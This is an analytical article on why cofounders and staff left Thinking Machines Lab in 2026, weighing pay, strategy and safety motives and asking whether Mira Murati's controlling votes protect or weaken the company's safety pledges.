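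OpenAI hired more people at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Zoph would work under Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, and that Metz and Schoenholz would work under Zoph. Two more employees left the next day, and four of the five who left that week joined OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, apparently a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that about nine others, out of roughly 100 employees, had joined OpenAI or received offers from it.

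In May 2026, Business Insider (2026) reviewed LinkedIn profiles and found that 13 of the 42 founding team members had left. Weng's exit in July brings the number to at least 14, a third of the team.

Zoph stayed at OpenAI only briefly. He was in charge of selling its AI to businesses, left in June, and had become a vice president of research at Google by August, according to Cadena 3's *Barret Zoph, cofundador de Thinking Machines, se une a Google*.

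The company grew from 29 employees at its launch to about 100 in January 2026, even as its founding team shrank. Soumith Chintala, a core developer of PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build models, joined from Meta. Murati made him chief technology officer on the day she announced Zoph's exit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, and Alec Radford, who led much of OpenAI's early work on language models, became advisers in 2025. None of the three is known mainly for safety work.

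### Competing accounts of Zoph's dismissal

Murati fired Zoph on Wednesday 14 January, and OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him. Thinking Machines and OpenAI disagree about why she fired him and what she knew at the time.

The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, that Murati told staff she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". In another account, summarised by The Decoder, the same outlet reported that she told a staff meeting the reasons were poor performance and talking to competitors. Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message during the meeting, reportedly surprising Murati.

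According to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, a source with direct knowledge told WIRED that the company's leaders believed Zoph had committed serious misconduct in 2025, and that this broke Murati's trust in him. The source also said that Murati fired him over later problems, before she knew he was going to OpenAI. WIRED later reported in *Thinking Machines Cofounder's Office Relationship Preceded His Termination* that the alleged misconduct was probably a relationship with a colleague in another department. Murati raised it with Zoph, their working relationship deteriorated over the following months, and he began talking to competitors, including Meta.

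Simo replied for OpenAI, saying publicly that the hiring had been in the works for several weeks. In a memo to staff, she wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, two days before Murati fired him, and that OpenAI didn't share Murati's concerns about him.

The dispute over timing may be smaller than it looks, since Zoph could have told Murati on Monday that he might leave but not where he was going. The allegations of misconduct come from unnamed people and remain unproven. None of these accounts includes an argument between Zoph and Murati about whether a model was safe, which is what matters for the safety pledges.

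### The two founders with safety backgrounds

Lilian Weng had the strongest safety record of the six cofounders. According to 爱范儿's *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026), a Chinese article on her resignation, she joined OpenAI in 2018 and worked on a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube. After the release of GPT-4, she started OpenAI's safety systems team, which had grown to more than 80 people by the time she left in 2024 as vice president of research and safety.

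Her last day at Thinking Machines Lab was 28 July 2026, thirteen days after Inkling's release. In her farewell note she wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She felt guilty about taking sick leave while her colleagues raced to finish Inkling. She considered a smaller role at the company but decided against it, because she would feel she was failing at any job she couldn't give her full energy. She planned to look for a more predictable job in AI, not as a cofounder, according to Dagens PS's *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare*.

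OpenAI confirmed the next day that Weng was coming back, Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*. Her new subject is recursive self-improvement, or using AI models to build better ones.

Weng's explanation that she was too ill to stay is believable, even though she joined another AI company within a day. A cofounder of a small company has to worry about money, hiring and whether the company will survive, while a researcher at a large one can concentrate on a single project. Murati replied that she was glad Weng was putting her health first. Other AI executives cut back their work for health reasons in 2026, including Simo at OpenAI and Greg Yang, a cofounder of xAI.

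Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He joined Thinking Machines Lab as chief scientist at its launch about six months later, according to TechCrunch's *Mira Murati’s startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders*. His best-known publication there is about more efficient fine-tuning rather than alignment. He still appears to hold the job in early December 2026. Patel (2026) interviewed him in September as one of several researchers at "openish" companies in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and there don't seem to have been any reports since then that he has left.

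### Pay, strategy or safety

People may leave an AI company because they want more money, disagree with its strategy, or think it is careless about safety. Only departures over safety would be direct evidence that the company was not keeping its founding pledges, and the reporting supports money and strategy much better as reasons.

Business Insider attributes the departures largely to very large pay offers from Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It also points out that early employees had just received their first equity. Startups usually pay staff partly in shares earned over several years, and anyone who leaves within the first year gets none. One would therefore expect a wave of exits around the first anniversary even at a company where everyone was happy with the safety work.

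There is also good evidence of a disagreement over strategy in January. According to *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, the company was behind its competitors in releasing products and was struggling to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. Two days before Murati fired Zoph, he and his allies urged her to make a deal with another company. Meta had discussed buying Thinking Machines Lab, and Murati had grown closer to the head of Anthropic, but neither led to a deal. Zoph had been talking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, since October. He may have wanted a sale because he thought the company couldn't succeed alone, or he may already have decided to leave.

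The pattern isn't unique to this company. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) gives four reasons why AI founders leave more readily than earlier technology founders did:

- Many of them are researchers at heart and have little attachment to running a business.
- AI companies build such similar products that the line between competing and collaborating blurs.
- New AI companies are relatively easy to start, so founders may not have put in the years of hard work that would make them want to stay.
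- Founders can get rich early, partly by selling some of their own shares to investors long before the company is listed.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) does not list safety among its explanations for departures, though these explanations are general and Axios acknowledges that each case is different. The article notes that Google also lost two prominent researchers to competitors in July.

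Nobody who left Thinking Machines Lab appears to have publicly given safety as a reason. This is informative because researchers sometimes do. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to products. The destinations also suggest other motives. None of the six people in the table went to Anthropic or a non-profit safety group, which would be natural choices for someone worried about carelessness. Weng went to work on making AI development faster, which many safety researchers consider one of the most dangerous things a laboratory can do. But someone with her experience could be very useful there, so her choice doesn't mean she stopped caring about safety.

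Silence is still weaker evidence than a denial, because people in a small industry have reasons not to criticise a former employer, and some sign agreements that restrict what they can say. The reasons for leaving are also public for only a few of the people who have left. At least eight members of the founding team left with little press attention, and any of them could have had concerns that never became public.

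### How departures can weaken a pledge anyway

A pledge without enforcement relies on people inside the company who are prepared to object when it is about to break its word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company is about to release a model before it has finished testing, and that each cofounder has a 50% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them objects is

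1 − 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of cofounders. With six it is about 98%, with four it is 94%, and with two it is 75%. The early departures hardly matter in this example, and the later ones matter more. Ordinary employees can object too, so the real decline may be smaller, but they have less influence than a founder and more to fear from an argument with the chief executive.

The cofounders also weren't interchangeable. Weng had run a safety team of 80 people, so she knew what serious testing involves and which parts a company in a hurry is tempted to skip. It isn't clear how much of the safety work at Thinking Machines Lab was her responsibility, but she was probably among the people there best placed to notice a problem and explain to Murati why it mattered. Chintala is an outstanding engineer, and there is no reason to think he is indifferent to safety. But he didn't help found the company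 on those pledges, and his reputation would suffer less than a cofounder's if the company broke them.

Losing staff can also make a company hurry. In January 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had released one product, and the exits had "rattled" some of its investors, according to The Decoder. A company in that position needs to show investors and remaining employees that it can produce something, which gives it a reason to release a model on schedule even if testers want more time. There is no sign that this happened with Inkling, and the company delayed releasing the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing them.

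The damage to the company's finances seems to have been limited. The $50 billion round didn't happen, but by November the company was negotiating at a valuation of about $40 billion, more than three times its 2025 level (Стаценко, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*).

### The safety work that came afterwards

Nearly all of the company's safety work, including the outside testing of Inkling, the safety grants and the work on hidden reasoning, came out after Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left. Apart from the Inkling testing, this work also came out after Weng left. The timing gives some reason to think that the departures did not weaken the company's commitment to safety.

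This is reasonable evidence that the January departures didn't remove the people who were keeping the company honest. It doesn't show that the departures helped, because the company had no model of its own in general release before July 2026. Most of the work would probably have appeared in 2026 regardless of who stayed.

It is too early to judge the effect of Weng's departure. Inkling was tested while she was still at the company, and the staged-release post came out within days of her last day, so she may have contributed to both. The company's later actions will be better evidence, including whether it publishes the fuller release framework it promised in that post.

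### Who has the votes

Murati's vote on the board is weighted so that she can outvote all the other directors together. Founding shareholders also have 100 times as many votes per share as ordinary shareholders. A founder with 1% of the shares would outvote ordinary shareholders holding the other 99%, by 100 votes to 99. It doesn't seem to be public whether the cofounders who left kept their extra votes.

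This arrangement can protect a safety pledge. Investors who have put in billions of dollars can't force Murati to release a model she considers dangerous, and she can refuse to sell the company to a less careful owner. It also limits the damage from the departures, since the person who launched the company and its pledges in 2025 still makes the final decision. But Murati could also drop the pledges without the other directors being able to outvote her, and nothing else would protect the pledges if she left.

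Murati has criticised this kind of dependence herself. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, in what Observer calls her first media interview since she founded the company, she said that governance "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances. She was reflecting on her time at OpenAI, where the board removed Altman in November 2023 and she served as interim chief executive for three days. She said that nobody had planned the transition and that OpenAI would have "imploded" if she hadn't intervened. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that she argued more broadly that the AI industry has too few structural checks.

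Murati's call for checks and balances doesn't fit well with her own voting rights. A defender could argue that a founder with a secure majority makes the company more stable, because the board can't remove her overnight as OpenAI's board did its chief executive, but that wouldn't provide the checks she asked for.

Murati's remedy was openness. She said that involving as many people as possible requires sharing knowledge and tools, and that this is partly why her company takes an open approach. Openness provides some check, because anyone with enough hardware can test Inkling, publish its faults and keep running it whatever Murati decides. But outsiders have no say in whether the company releases its next model. Anthropic has gone further by letting a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, choose some of its directors. Murati could give independent directors a veto over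 releasing any model that fails a published safety threshold and keep her majority on everything else, but the company would first have to publish such a threshold.
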